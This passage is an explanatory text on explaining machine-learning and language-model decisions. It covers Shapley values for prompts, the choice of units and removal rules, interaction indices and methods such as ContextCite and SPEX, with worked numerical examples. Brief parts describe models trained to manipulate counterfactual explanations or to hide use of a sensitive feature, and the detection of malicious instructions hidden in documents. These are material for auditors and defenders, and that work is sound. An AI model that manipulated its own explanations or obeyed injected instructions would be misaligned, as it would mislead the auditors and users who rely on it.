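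Counterfactual explanations are vulnerable in a different way, because a gradient-based search can miss the closest counterfactual. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated*, trained models so that slightly altering the starting input led the search to a much closer counterfactual. Auditors who used the original inputs would conclude that two groups needed changes of similar size to get a better decision. After the alteration, members of one group could get it with changes up to 20 times smaller.

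Every counterfactual in such a case can be valid, so checking that it changes the decision won't expose the manipulation. The problem is that a smaller change would also have changed the decision. Slack and colleagues found that adding noise to the search's starting point, using fewer features or training a smaller model made the manipulation less effective. A search that tries every small change avoids this vulnerability, but it's only practical when there are few features.

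### Warning signs

A user can detect many of these problems with a few extra model calls. Detecting others requires access to the training process or the reference data, so an outside applicant would have to rely on an auditor.

| Possible failure | Check | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| A positive score suggests the wrong direction | Raise the feature slightly and run the model again | The output falls or stays the same |
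| A feature gets points without playing a part | Try its other possible values, leaving the rest of the input alone | The output never changes |
| Collinear features make the ranking unstable | Retrain at least five times with different seeds | The features change places |
| Two methods answer different questions | Compare them using the same output and reference | The disagreement disappears |
| A model hides its use of a sensitive feature | Change that feature in real cases, keeping the rest of each case plausible | The output changes much more than the attribution suggested |
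| A company has selected a misleading reference | Draw a new random sample from the full data | A sensitive feature's score rises sharply |
| A counterfactual is not minimal | Repeat the search from several slightly altered inputs | A much closer counterfactual appears |

For the retraining check, Caraker and colleagues suggest dividing the average gap between two features by its standard error and treating the features as tied if the ratio is below 1.96. If the average gap across 25 models is 2 points, with a standard deviation of 10, the standard error is 2 and the ratio is 1, so the features should not be ranked.

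If removing a feature doesn't change the output, the feature may be irrelevant, or another feature may be enough to produce the same output without it. In the guarantor example, the loan is still approved if either the guarantor or the savings is removed, but it is refused if both are. Testing features in pairs distinguishes a backup of this kind from an irrelevant feature.

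## Applying Shapley values to a language model's prompt

The Shapley formula works the same way for a prompt as for a loan form. The analyst chooses the features, decides how to make them absent and picks a number to explain. *Shapley in Context* (Chen and Guo, 2026) gives an example in which all three choices are easy. BART-Large-MNLI, a Meta language model that can sort texts into categories, takes as input a sentence describing a company as "a leading AI lending marketplace". The features are "AI" and "lending", and deleting either word leaves a normal sentence. The number to explain is the model's probability that the company belongs to the technology sector.

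| Words present | Probability of "technology" | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| neither | 0.24 | −1.15 |
| "AI" | 0.82 | 1.52 |
| "lending" | 0.05 | −2.94 |
| both | 0.56 | 0.24 |

"AI" raises the probability by 0.58 if it is added before "lending" and by 0.51 if it is added after, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.545. "Lending" lowers the probability by 0.19 if it is added first and by 0.26 if it is added second, so its Shapley value is −0.225. The two values sum to 0.32, the difference in probability between the full sentence and the sentence without either word.

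Most prompts are longer than this, and deleting parts of them often leaves text that nobody would write. The analyst's choices then strongly influence the result.

### Choosing the units

TokenSHAP (Goldshmidt and Horovicz, 2024) gives every token a score, but many tokens mean little on their own. *TabSHAP* (Chaudhary, Agarwal and Alladi, 2026) explains language models that classify table rows written out as text. In such a prompt, "Age: 50" takes up four tokens, and deleting only the "5" changes the age to 0. TabSHAP therefore treats each field and its label as one unit, and it leaves the instructions around the fields unchanged.

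Mohammadi (2024), in *Token Noise and the Illusion of Preference*, mostly uses words rather than tokens as the units of the prompt, because people write and edit words. Words also allow comparisons between models, since each model splits the same text into tokens differently.

Larger units suit longer prompts. *TextGenSHAP* (Enouen, Nakhost and colleagues, 2023) first scores whole documents, then the sentences in the most important documents, and finally the words in the most important sentences. This saves a lot of time, but a word in a low-scoring document gets no score of its own.

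The choice of units affects how much credit each part of the prompt gets, as well as how detailed the explanation is. Suppose a model gives a certain answer only if three particular words are all present. If each word is a separate unit, each gets a third of the credit. If the analyst joins two of them into a phrase, the phrase and the remaining word each get half, although the prompt and the model are the same.

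### Making a unit absent

The simplest way to make a unit absent is to delete it. This works well for table fields or a list of symptoms, because a shorter list is still a list. In running text, deletion can leave a fragment or change the meaning of the surrounding words. Replacing the unit with a placeholder at least shows that something is missing. Mohammadi replaces absent words with underscores, and Enouen and colleagues replace absent tokens with a padding token, which normally fills up short inputs. Mesa-Cucalon, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?*, instead hide absent tokens from the model's attention. Each hidden token keeps its place in the input, but no other position can use it. This method requires access to the model's internals, so it isn't model-agnostic.

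Each of these rules can produce an input unlike anything in the model's training data, such as a question in which half the words are underscores. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* argues that the change in output then reflects how the model extrapolates to strange inputs, and may have little to do with the word's role in the original prompt. Guide Labs, which wrote the paper, avoids this problem by training its own model, Steerling-8B, on masked text. On benchmarks, Steerling-8B came within about 10 percent of the average for open models of similar size trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation. But this approach doesn't help explain an existing model.

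The removal rule affects some conclusions much more than others. Mesa-Cucalon and colleagues study models that answer questions about images but sometimes rely on learned associations instead of the picture, for example by calling a banana yellow when the one shown is a different color. They combine the Shapley values of the question and the image into a score that is high when the words move the answer towards what the model would say without the picture. They computed it for 100 questions using six removal rules. Only two of the alternatives to hiding tokens from attention changed how the method removed words, one by inserting the padding token and the other by inserting an average of the model's internal representations of words.

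The ranking of the questions hardly changed, with rank correlations of 0.986 for the padding token and 0.947 for the average. But for questions that the model got wrong, the mean score was 0.18 with attention hiding, 0.03 with the padding token and −0.15 with the average. An analyst could therefore use any of the three rules to find the answers most likely to come from habit, but could reach opposite conclusions about whether the words pulled wrong answers towards the habitual one, depending on the rule.

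Mesa-Cucalon and colleagues also compared the rules on a case with a known answer. If a rule truly removes the whole image, the model's answer should match its answer to the text alone. Attention hiding came much closer to this than the other five rules. An analyst can check a rule for text similarly, by replacing an optional sentence with placeholders and comparing the model's answer with its answer to a prompt written without that sentence.

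### Turning the answer into a number

If the model chooses between a few fixed answers, the analyst can explain either an answer's probability or its log-odds. In the company example, "lending" has a larger effect with "AI" when measured in probability, but a larger effect without "AI" when measured in log-odds. It lowers the probability by 0.19 without "AI" and 0.26 with it, and lowers the log-odds by 1.79 without "AI" and 1.28 with it. The Shapley values in log-odds are 2.93 for "AI" and −1.53 for "lending".

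Log-odds can show changes that are hard to see in probabilities. In one of Mohammadi's tests, Google's Gemma 4 31B chose between two flights while the number of blank lines after the question varied. The probability of the cheaper flight never rose above one in a thousand, but its log-odds varied by 5.19 units. This variation matters when studying how sensitive the model is, but not when recording only its choice.

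A single answer can also correspond to several tokens, such as "Yes" and "yes". Chaudhary and colleagues add up the probabilities of all the variants among the ten most likely tokens. They then compare the class probabilities with those for the complete prompt, and convert the difference into a similarity between 0 and 1. The similarity reflects changes in the model's confidence even if the most likely class stays the same, but it doesn't show the direction of those changes. If the probability of a high income is 0.7 with the complete prompt, the similarity falls whether removing a field lowers that probability to 0.5 or raises it to 0.9.

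For free-text answers, the analyst can measure similarity by comparing embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. Texts with similar meanings usually have similar embeddings, but two long answers that differ only in one crucial detail may also have almost identical embeddings.

Enouen and colleagues record which answer each coalition produces, so they don't have to list the possible answers in advance. Suppose a prompt contains ten documents and the question of who won the first Nobel Prize in Physics. If adding one document changes the answer from Marie Curie to Wilhelm Röntgen, that document gets credit for "Röntgen". A document that changes the answer back gets credit for "Curie" but no penalty for removing "Röntgen". The credit for one answer can therefore add up to more than the total difference between including all the documents and including none.

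Some methods also simplify the Shapley formula. Chaudhary and colleagues follow TokenSHAP in sampling coalitions and scoring each feature by the average value of the coalitions with it minus the average value of those without it. They acknowledge that this is only a proxy for the Shapley value. In the example of three words that are all needed for an answer, this calculation would give each word a quarter of the credit instead of a third, even if it used every coalition. Their method then subtracts the lowest score from all the scores and rescales them to add up to 1, so the lowest-scoring feature always gets zero, even if it has a large effect, and no feature can have a negative score.

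### When the same prompt gives different answers

A loan model always gives the same form the same score, but a language model that samples its answers may respond differently to the same prompt. Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik (2025) examined how this affects whether the Shapley axioms hold in *llmSHAP*. They gave GPT-4.1 mini lists of a patient's symptoms and asked for the most likely disease. Each symptom was a feature, and the value of a coalition of symptoms was the similarity between the embeddings of the model's answer for that coalition and its answer for the full list.

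Shapley values add up to the total difference because the values of the intermediate coalitions cancel out. Suppose the symptoms are fever and cough. The calculation adds half the value of "fever alone" to fever's score and subtracts half of it from cough's score. If the analyst runs the model separately for each score, the similarity for "fever alone" might be 0.8 the first time and 0.6 the second. With all other values unchanged, the two attributions then add up to 0.1 more than the total difference. Averaging several answers for each coalition reduces such errors but may not eliminate them.

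Naudot and colleagues solve this by storing the answer for each coalition and reusing it wherever that coalition appears. Every value then cancels exactly, and the attributions satisfy efficiency, symmetry and the null-player axiom. With ten symptoms, caching also reduces the number of calls to 1,024, compared with 10,240 if the analyst reruns the model for every comparison.

However, the axioms then hold only for the cached answers. An analyst who clears the cache and starts again may get different attributions that also add up exactly. Naudot and colleagues warn that caching can make the model look less random than it is. The null-player axiom applies only if the stored answers with and without a symptom have the same value. A symptom with no influence on the model's answers can still get a nonzero score, because the two prompts receive separate random answers. It makes sense to use a cache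 within each run, repeat the whole calculation with an empty cache, and report how much the attributions vary.

### A choice between two flights

An analyst who can read the model's probabilities avoids this source of randomness. Mohammadi uses these probabilities to audit language models that stand in for people in market research. The audit examines how much of a model's choice depends on the products and how much on the wording of the question. The paper first appeared in 2024, and its current version tests models from 2026.

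In the main example, a model chooses between two flights from Chicago to Atlanta and has to reply with just "A" or "B". Flight A costs $200 and takes five hours, and Flight B costs $350 and takes two hours. Mohammadi divides the prompt into 49 pieces. Each price or travel time is one piece, and the others are words, line breaks and the punctuation after the prices and times. The output is the log-odds of "A" over "B". For each of 1,000 random orders, the calculation begins with underscores in place of the words and restores the pieces one by one.

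Mohammadi then added up the absolute Shapley values of the two prices and two travel times, and divided by the sum for all 49 pieces. For Meta's Muse Glimmer, this share was 11.2 percent, with a 95 percent interval for sampling error of 9.8 to 12.4 percent. The most influential piece was the "B." at the end of the instruction to answer with A or B. Mohammadi repeated the calculation for sixteen versions of the question, covering every combination of the prices and times. The models' median shares ranged from 8.6 percent for Muse Glimmer to 37.7 percent for Gemma 4 31B.

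These percentages depend on how many pieces there are. If all 49 had equal credit, the four prices and times would together get 8.2 percent. They get 11.2 percent, so on average each has about 1.4 times as much credit as one of the other pieces.

A low share also doesn't mean that the models ignored the prices and times. In ten of the sixteen versions, one flight was better in one respect and no worse in the other. In all ten, all four models chose the better flight with a probability above 90 percent. The table uses Muse Glimmer's log-odds for the original question to show how much depends on the measure. A positive number favors Flight A.

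| Piece | Shapley value | Effect when added alone | Leave-one-out effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| "$200" (Flight A) | 0.19 | 0.25 | 1.88 |
| "5 hours" (Flight A) | −0.20 | 0.25 | −1.94 |
| "$350" (Flight B) | −0.03 | −0.25 | 1.50 |
| "2 hours" (Flight B) | −0.37 | 0.06 | −2.31 |
| "B." in the instruction | −1.30 | −4.94 | −2.00 |

Replacing "$200" with an underscore in the complete question lowers the probability of Flight A from 44 percent to about 11 percent. The price's Shapley value is only 0.19 because it averages over many prompts in which most other words are missing and a price means little. The $350 price of Flight B even has a slightly negative Shapley value, although in the complete question it clearly favors Flight A.

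The leave-one-out effects are more relevant for understanding how the question works as written. The Shapley values explain how the model gets from a page of underscores to its answer, and the instruction unsurprisingly plays a large part in that. Mohammadi reports both, which is good general practice, because the 11.2 percent figure alone could easily lead a reader to believe that the prices and times hardly matter.

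Mohammadi tested the result's robustness on the flight questions with another model, Qwen 3.8 27B, and found a median share of 19.1 percent. The share stayed between 16.4 and 24.6 percent when Mohammadi deleted absent words, replaced them with random tokens, or explained the probability or its logarithm instead of the log-odds. This is good evidence that the removal rule hardly affects the overall share for this model and type of question, but individual words' scores could still change.

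Grouping the words had a much larger effect. When Mohammadi combined each price or time with the words around it, for a total of ten units, the median share rose to 40.8 percent. With the four prices and times as separate units and everything else as a fifth, it rose to 64.7 percent. A statement such as "the products received a minority of the credit" is therefore incomplete without the list of units.

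### Changing the wording instead of removing it

An analyst can avoid strange inputs by treating edits to the prompt as features. Each edit is present or absent, and every coalition is a complete question that someone might have written. Mohammadi chose ten small changes to the flight question, such as replacing "Flight" with "Option" or a comma with a semicolon, and added a $150 change in the price of Flight A as an eleventh. Eleven edits give 2,048 combinations, few enough to calculate the Shapley values exactly.

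For Muse Glimmer and Qwen, the ten edits together received more credit than the price change in half of the sixteen versions of the question. For the two Gemma models in the study, the price change received more credit in three quarters of the versions. The edits also weakened the effect of the price on Muse Glimmer. Raising the price of Flight A lowered its log-odds by 3.25 with the original wording and by 2.50 after all ten edits.

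The same approach can test whether a finding depends on one particular wording. Sellers write "only $200" to make a price seem low. Adding "only" to the original question raised Muse Glimmer's probability of choosing the cheaper flight from 43.8 to 53.1 percent, so a researcher could have reported that the technique affects the model as it is supposed to affect people. Mohammadi then added "only" to all 1,024 versions that the ten edits can produce. Muse Glimmer's probability fell in 429 of them, rose in 347 and stayed the same in 248, with an average effect close to zero. Both Gemma models became less likely to choose the cheaper flight in nearly every version.

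Four invisible characters after the original question raised the probability to 53.1 percent for Muse Glimmer, just as the word "only" did. A researcher has to change the wording to find this kind of sensitivity, because asking the same question many times leaves the prompt and its probabilities unchanged.

A sentence in the prompt can also have a large effect but a small attribution. With no description of the respondent, Gemma 4 12B chose the cheaper flight with a probability of 91.5 percent. Adding the sentence "You are a consumer" lowered this to 56.2 percent, yet the sentence received only about 1 percent of the credit. It acted mainly through interaction, by changing how the model responded to the rest of the prompt.

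### Cost and limited access

The number of units largely determines how much computation an explanation takes. The table gives the number of prompts needed for one version of the flight question.

| Analysis | Prompts |
|---|---|
| One change to the wording | 2 |
| Leave-one-out for all 49 pieces | 50 |
| Four prices and times, with the rest as one unit | 32 |
| Ten phrases | 1,024 |
| Ten edits and a price change | 2,048 |
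| Shapley values for all 49 pieces, from 1,000 orders | 50,000 |

Long prompts also make each call slower. In 2023, Enouen and colleagues found that one ordinary Shapley explanation of a ten-document prompt took 12 to 20 hours on a single graphics processor, using 100 random orders. They cut this to 10 minutes for the smaller of two models and 66 minutes for the larger by scoring documents before sentences and words and using a faster way to generate the answers. For a model that processes each document separately, they could score whole documents in under ten seconds. Some of these speedups require access to the model's internals.

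Naudot and colleagues reduce the number of calls with a sliding window. The method removes only combinations of neighboring features and leaves everything outside the window in place. With ten features and a window of three, it takes at most 64 calls instead of 1,024. But it never removes two distant features together, so it can miss that one is a backup for the other. Its scores also violate efficiency and symmetry.

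Another option is to train a separate model to predict the Shapley values. Mesa-Cucalon and colleagues' version takes 0.13 seconds per question, compared with 23 seconds for Kernel SHAP with 1,500 coalitions. Its overall scores for reliance on habit correlated at about 0.99 with Kernel SHAP's. However, Kernel SHAP with 200 coalitions did slightly better on this measure and took 3.3 seconds. The trained predictor is worthwhile for explaining many answers from the same model, if the analyst can read that model's internal states.

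Closed models such as Claude and GPT often hide some or all of their token probabilities. Mohammadi suggests asking the same question many times, with "A" and "B" as the only options, and estimating the probabilities from the replies. Log-odds are difficult to estimate this way. If "A" has a probability of one in a thousand, a hundred replies will usually contain no "A", and the estimated log-odds will be infinite.

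The probability itself is easier to explain. Even a single reply per prompt, counted as 1 for "A" and 0 for "B", gives an unbiased estimate. With 1,000 orders, randomness in the replies contributes at most about 0.022 to the standard error of each attribution. That is precise enough to find the most influential words, but probably not to rank the others. Any instructions about the reply format also become part of the prompt, so the analyst should report them.

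*Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* describes a method that needs only text and produces explanations without calling the original model. It first trains a scoring model on recorded prompts and responses to score genuine pairs better than mismatched ones. A second model then learns to select the prompt sentences that best fit a chosen sentence in the response. The paper calls these attributions observational rather than causal. For example, the method might select a prompt sentence because it shares a topic with the response, even if deleting it would not have changed the response.

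### Where the method is useful

Molnar argues that Shapley values can explain next-token prediction without new theory, because it is a form of classification. Chen and Guo add that the attributions meet certain expectations about words, as long as the analyst uses a single reference text. If replacing the reference word with the actual word never lowers the output, whatever the other words are, the actual word's attribution can't be negative, because the Shapley value is then an average of effects that are all zero or positive. Similarly, if one word always gives at least as high an output as another in the same position, it gets at least as large an attribution.

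One example uses FinBERT, a language model that rates the sentiment of financial texts from −1 to 1. In a sentence reporting strong earnings, "strong" has an attribution of 0.95. If the company reports "stable" earnings instead, "stable" gets 0.57, and the attribution for "earnings" rises from 0.05 to 0.34 because "stable" conveys little on its own.

The condition is hard to meet because it must hold for every combination of the other words. "Strong" would probably fail it if another feature could be the word "not", and "only $200" failed it in hundreds of ordinary wordings. The leave-one-out effect also meets both expectations, because it is one of the effects that the Shapley value averages. The theorem is therefore a reason to trust Shapley values in simple cases, but not to prefer them to leave-one-out.

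Shapley values can also help diagnose errors. Chen and Guo gave the BART model a description of a hedge fund that trades using artificial intelligence. The model gave technology a probability of 64 percent and finance 14 percent. The phrase "artificial intelligence and machine learning" added 0.50 to the probability of technology, while "quantitative investment management" added 0.11 to that of finance. Chen and Guo concluded that the model responded too weakly to financial terms and might need more training on financial texts. A developer can test that idea by trying other financial phrases.

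Chen and Guo's largest experiment used the risk sections of companies' annual reports. ChatGPT-5.2 rated each company's risk from 0 to 10. Each risk heading and the text under it counted as one feature. Silicon Valley Bank's report for 2022, the year before it collapsed, had only six headings, and the calculation took about 10 seconds. Of the bank's 10 points, credit risks received 4.04 and market and liquidity risks 2.75. General risks, which could apply to almost any company, received 0.22. Chen and Guo repeated the calculation 30 times to measure the variation, and the 95 percent intervals extended at most about 0.12 points on either side.

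These units are well chosen because each heading has a clear meaning and a report without one of them is still readable. The attributions are plausible, since rising interest rates and a lack of liquidity contributed to the collapse. But ChatGPT-5.2 was released years after the bank failed and may have been trained on text about the collapse. It also gave Wells Fargo, which did not collapse, an average score of 10.0. The narrow intervals show that the model's ratings were consistent, not that they were right. Repeating the calculation without the bank's name and other identifying details would help to show how much the ratings depended on hindsight.

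## Words that act together

"Her acting never fails to impress" is praise, although "never" and "fails" are both negative words. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) uses this sentence to illustrate what separate scores for each word leave out. Suppose a model's sentiment score depends on the two words as follows.

| Words present | Score |
|---|---|
| neither | 0 |
| "never" | −2 |
| "fails" | −2 |
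| both | 2 |

Whichever word comes first lowers the score by 2, and the other then raises it by 4, so each has a Shapley value of 1. Two words that each independently added 1 point would get the same values. Deleting one of those words would lower the score from 2 to 1, but deleting "never" lowers it from 2 to −2. The interaction between "never" and "fails" is 2 − (−2) − (−2) + 0 = 6 points. As in the loan model, each Shapley value is the feature's own effect, here −2, plus half of the interaction.

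### The repeated-word argument

Most large language models are transformers, neural networks built around attention. Leemann, Fastowski and colleagues (2024) proved in *Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models* that a simplified transformer cannot represent an additive model of its input. In an additive model, each token has a fixed weight, which may depend on its position, and the output is a constant plus the sum of the weights.

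The proof uses a text that consists of one token repeated several times, such as "perfect perfect perfect". If "perfect" has a weight of 1.5 in every position, the output of an additive model rises by 1.5 with each copy. A transformer's output stays the same, for the following reasons:

1. For each token, an attention layer computes a list of numbers called a value vector. It then takes a weighted average of these vectors, using attention weights that softmax forces to sum to 1.
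2. In a text with k copies of "perfect", all the value vectors are identical and each has a weight of 1/k.
3. The weighted average is k × (1/k) times the vector, which is the vector itself, regardless of k.
4. The rest of the layer therefore receives the same input for one copy as for ten, and produces the same output.

Every position still holds the same vector after the first layer, so the argument also applies to each later layer. It covers all additive models except those whose output is constant or depends on the first token alone.

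The proof's main simplification is that its transformer has no information about position. Real models mark each token's position, so they can distinguish ten copies from one. Leemann and colleagues reply that a real model would still have to undo the softmax for every possible text, and that there are far more texts than a network of realistic size could memorize. This argument is weaker than the proof, because a network can learn a rule without memorizing every case. For example, a model with access to the text's length could give every token equal attention and multiply the average by the length.

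The researchers also tested ordinary models with position information. They generated texts from a vocabulary of ten words and gave them labels whose log-odds followed an exactly additive rule. They then trained three older language models, BERT, DistilBERT and GPT-2, on these texts. All three produced almost the same output however many times "perfect" was repeated, and adding layers did not help. A simple network without attention followed the additive rule closely. This suggests that the difficulty also arises in practice, at least for models of this size.

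### Does the theorem count against SHAP?

Leemann and colleagues argue that their result casts doubt on SHAP, LIME and other methods that give each token one score. In one test, "perfect" had a true weight of 1.5. SHAP approximately recovered this weight from the network without attention, but for BERT and GPT-2 its scores were too high in short texts and too low in long ones.

But SHAP was describing these models correctly. If a model's output stays about the same however often "perfect" appears, the copies share a fixed total, so each gets less as the text grows. The models had failed to learn the rule behind the data. This is a serious problem for a scientist who wants to discover that rule from the explanation, but not for an auditor who wants to know how the model behaves.

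The theorem is also about exact additivity over all texts up to a maximum length, whereas a Shapley explanation averages over altered versions of a single prompt. Shapley values are well defined for any value function, however strongly the features interact, so the loan model has them even though it is not additive either.

The theorem is a reason not to use a score to predict the effect of removing a word. Leemann and colleagues note that people can take a token's score of 1 to mean that removing the token should lower the output by 1. For "never", the actual drop is 4. The size of such errors depends on the prompt and the choice of units, so researchers have to measure it.

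### Two scores for each word

Leemann and colleagues propose a surrogate called SLALOM, which gives each token a value v and an importance s. It predicts the log-odds as

Σ α(i) × v(i), where α(i) = e^s(i) / Σ e^s(j)

Both sums run over all the tokens in the text. A token's value is the output for a text containing only that token. Its importance determines how much it counts when other tokens are present.

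Suppose a model's log-odds are 2 for "excellent" alone, 1 for "the" alone and 1.9 for both together. If the combined score is a weighted average of the separate scores, "excellent" has a weight of 0.9 and "the" a weight of 0.1. The difference in their importance is ln(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2. In a movie review that Leemann and colleagues analyzed, "the" also had a positive value, but its importance was so low that other words easily outweighed it.

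If a model follows this formula exactly, 2n − 1 model calls on texts of one or two tokens are enough to find all the scores for n different tokens. This calculation is numerically unstable, so the researchers instead fit SLALOM to a larger sample of texts. One version is fitted to copies of the original text with some tokens removed. When the researchers removed up to ten random tokens from a text, this version predicted the change in output with up to 70 percent less squared error than the next best method. With 5,000 samples, it took 3.8 seconds per explanation, compared with 11.6 for SHAP. However, the two methods had the same average result on a deletion test of how well they ranked the words in movie reviews.

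SLALOM can't represent the positive meaning of "never fails" when both words are negative on their own. Its output is a weighted average of the tokens' values, so two words that each score −2 alone also score −2 together. Leemann and colleagues acknowledge that their method scores individual tokens and does not cover the meaning of phrases. SLALOM captures how attention is divided among tokens, but representing a phrase with its own meaning requires a score for the combination.

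### Where simple addition works

Using larger units can remove the need for such a score. If each sentence is a feature, "Her acting never fails to impress" is one positive feature that already includes the interaction between its words.

Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024) found in *CONTEXTCITE* that an additive surrogate often works well at the level of sentences. Their method explains an answer by scoring the sentences in the documents supplied with a question. It deletes random sets of sentences and measures how likely the model is to produce the original answer each time. It converts these probabilities to log-odds and fits a linear surrogate with one weight per sentence.

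In an example about the weather in Antarctica, the documents contained 98 sentences, but the researchers used only 32 altered versions. Ordinary regression cannot determine 98 weights from 32 measurements, because many sets of weights fit equally well. ContextCite uses Lasso regression, which favors solutions where most weights are zero. This works if only a few sentences matter, and here two sentences accounted for most of the effect. Removing both lowered the log-odds by about the sum of their separate effects, so the surrogate predicted the results of new random deletions well.

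Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested the method with two language models on up to 1,000 examples from each of three data sets, covering question answering and news summaries. With 32 altered versions, it generally matched or outperformed leave-one-out, attention weights, gradients and a measure of text similarity. The method can also find malicious instructions hidden in a document, which it ranked as the most influential part of the text in more than 95 percent of tests.

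*AttriBoT* (Liu, Kandpal and Raffel, 2024) provides further evidence that sentence effects often add up. On HotpotQA, a data set of questions that require information from several documents, the effect of removing a whole paragraph correlated at 0.97 with the sum of the effects of removing its sentences one at a time.

Two sentences that state the same fact can substitute for each other, and sentences can depend on each other when the answer requires combining them. In one HotpotQA example with 128 sentences, human annotators marked three as necessary, and Kang and colleagues' method identified the same three as the most important group of that size.

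Adding up scores for the parts of a prompt can therefore predict a model's behavior on altered versions of that prompt, even though the model is not additive over all texts. The evidence is strongest when the parts are sentences and only a few of them matter.

### Scoring pairs and larger groups

When simple addition fails, an analyst can give scores to groups of features as well. For features i and j and a coalition T of other features, the interaction is

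v(T ∪ {i, j}) − v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T ∪ {j}) + v(T)

The interaction between two features may depend on which other features are present, so an interaction index averages it over all the possible coalitions T. *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (Thies, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) describes a family of such indices that differ in how they weight the coalitions. The Shapley interaction index gives each size of coalition the same total weight, while the Banzhaf interaction index gives every coalition the same weight. In the loan model, the interaction between a steady job and low debt is 20 points with or without a long credit history, so both indices give 20. The same kind of calculation has more terms for larger groups, with eight for three features and sixteen for four.

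Interactions are easy to calculate when there are very few features. *More Is Not Always Better* (2026) examines five components of the instructions given to a language-model agent. Five components form only 32 coalitions, so the study could calculate every interaction exactly. It found 183 cases where a component added more to a larger set than to a smaller one. Choosing components one at a time can miss combinations like these.

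With more features, an analyst can sample the coalitions, but the number of groups that need a score also grows quickly.

| Features | Pairs | Groups of three | Groups of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 190 | 1,140 | 15,504 |
| 100 | 4,950 | 161,700 | about 75 million |
| 1,000 | 499,500 | about 166 million | about 8 trillion |

Methods that estimate a score for every group of features up to a chosen size soon become impractical as the number of features grows. Kang and colleagues put the limit for these methods at about 20 features, enough for a sentence but not a page.

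### Finding the few groups that matter

Kang and colleagues' method, SPEX, avoids trying every group by assuming that only a few have large effects. It writes the model's output as

f(S) = Σ (−1)^|S ∩ T| × F(T)

where S is the set of words present and the sum runs over every possible group T. The coefficient F(T) is added if an even number of the group's words are present and subtracted if the number is odd. This is the version of the Fourier transform for yes/no inputs.

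For "never" and "fails", the coefficients are −0.5 for the empty group, −0.5 for each word and 1.5 for the pair. With both words present, the output is −0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 1.5 = 2, as in the original table. Multiplying the pair's coefficient by 4 gives the interaction of 6.

The transform is sparse if nearly all the coefficients are close to zero. SPEX then finds the large ones by choosing carefully which words to hide:

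1. It queries the model with sets of masks, or patterns of hidden words, whose structure makes the coefficients combine into a few hundred sums. If few coefficients are large, many of these sums contain only one of them.
2. It repeats the queries after switching certain words from hidden to visible or the reverse. A coefficient changes sign if the switched words include an odd number of words from its group.
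3. The pattern of sign changes identifies the group. SPEX subtracts the coefficient from the other sums that contain it, which can isolate further coefficients, and continues until it finds no more.

Suppose a large coefficient belongs to one of seven words. The first switch covers words 1, 3, 5 and 7, the second covers 2, 3, 6 and 7, and the third covers 4, 5, 6 and 7. If the sign changes after only the first and third switches, the coefficient belongs to word 5. Larger groups and noisy outputs require more switches. SPEX chooses them with an error-correcting code, the technique receivers use to repair damaged digital messages.

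With Kang and colleagues' settings, SPEX needs roughly 40,000 model calls for a text of 1,000 words. That is a lot of computation, but far less than testing each of the 8 trillion possible groups of five words. The researchers tested SPEX on movie reviews and two question-answering data sets. For long inputs, it was up to 20 percent better than single-feature scores at reconstructing the model's output when random words or sentences were hidden.

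The usual measure of reconstruction is R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always predicting the average. For "never fails", starting at 0 and adding each word's Shapley value predicts scores of 0, 1, 1 and 2, but the actual scores are 0, −2, −2 and 2. The R² is −0.64, worse than always predicting the average. The best possible additive surrogate has an R² of only 0.18, while a surrogate with a term for the pair reaches 1. Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) note in *ProxySPEX* that SHAP's R² was also below zero in the SPEX experiments. However, the test hides about half of the features at random, and the Shapley formula is not designed to minimize errors on such inputs.

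Kang and colleagues also used SPEX to investigate a mistake by GPT-4o mini, an OpenAI model from 2024. They changed the trolley problem so that the trolley was heading away from the five people, which left no reason to pull the lever. When asked whether it was true that one should not pull the lever, the model wrongly answered "false" 92.1 percent of the time. SHAP gave the most negative scores to the two occurrences of "trolley". SPEX found a negative interaction among those two words, "pulling" and "lever". Kang and colleagues suggest that the model was responding to the familiar version of the puzzle. A developer could test this by describing the same situation without a trolley or a lever.

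### Reducing the number of model calls

Butler and colleagues report that SPEX needs about 20,000 calls for 100 features. They found that large interactions usually come with large coefficients for smaller groups of the same features. In experiments on movie reviews and image captions, they took the groups with the largest coefficients and removed one feature from each. More than 80 percent of the resulting smaller groups also had coefficients among the largest.

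ProxySPEX uses this pattern. It hides random sets of features, records the model's outputs and fits gradient-boosted decision trees to them. A tree can split on one word and then on another, so it can build up an interaction step by step. ProxySPEX then calculates the trees' Fourier coefficients and keeps the largest. On the review and caption tasks, it reconstructed the outputs as accurately as SPEX with about a tenth as many model calls. Across four data sets, it was about 15 to 25 percent more accurate on average than Lasso regression. Lasso stopped improving as the number of calls grew, which suggests that its remaining errors came from interactions.

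Trees can miss an interaction if the individual features have no average effect. Suppose the score were 2 when both or neither of two words were present, and −2 when only one was. Splitting on either word alone would not improve the predictions, so neither would be favored as the first split. Butler and colleagues confirmed in simulations that the trees performed worse when interactions came without the usual effects from smaller groups of the same features.

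ProxySHAP, a method from Thies and colleagues, also fits trees but calculates interaction indices directly from them, which is much faster than using Fourier coefficients. Across 54 data sets, it had lower errors than ProxySPEX and an earlier regression method. Many of the models it explained were also made of trees, which may have favored it, but its errors were also lower on language models and other types of model. The researchers tried every coalition to calculate the correct answers only when there were at most 25 features.

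ProxySHAP can also correct for the trees' errors by estimating interactions in the part of the output the trees failed to predict. This correction becomes unreliable for large groups. Thies and colleagues recommend it for fewer than 30 features, or when the number of model calls is much larger than n^(k−1), where n is the number of features and k is the largest group size. For groups of three among 100 features, that means far more than 10,000 calls.

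### Reading a list of interactions

Butler and colleagues acknowledge that interactions are harder to understand than single scores. Even "never fails" has several correct descriptions.

| Description | "never" | "fails" | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley values | 1 | 1 | no separate score |
| Shapley interaction index | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| AND terms | −2 | −2 | 6 |
| Fourier coefficients | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1.5 |

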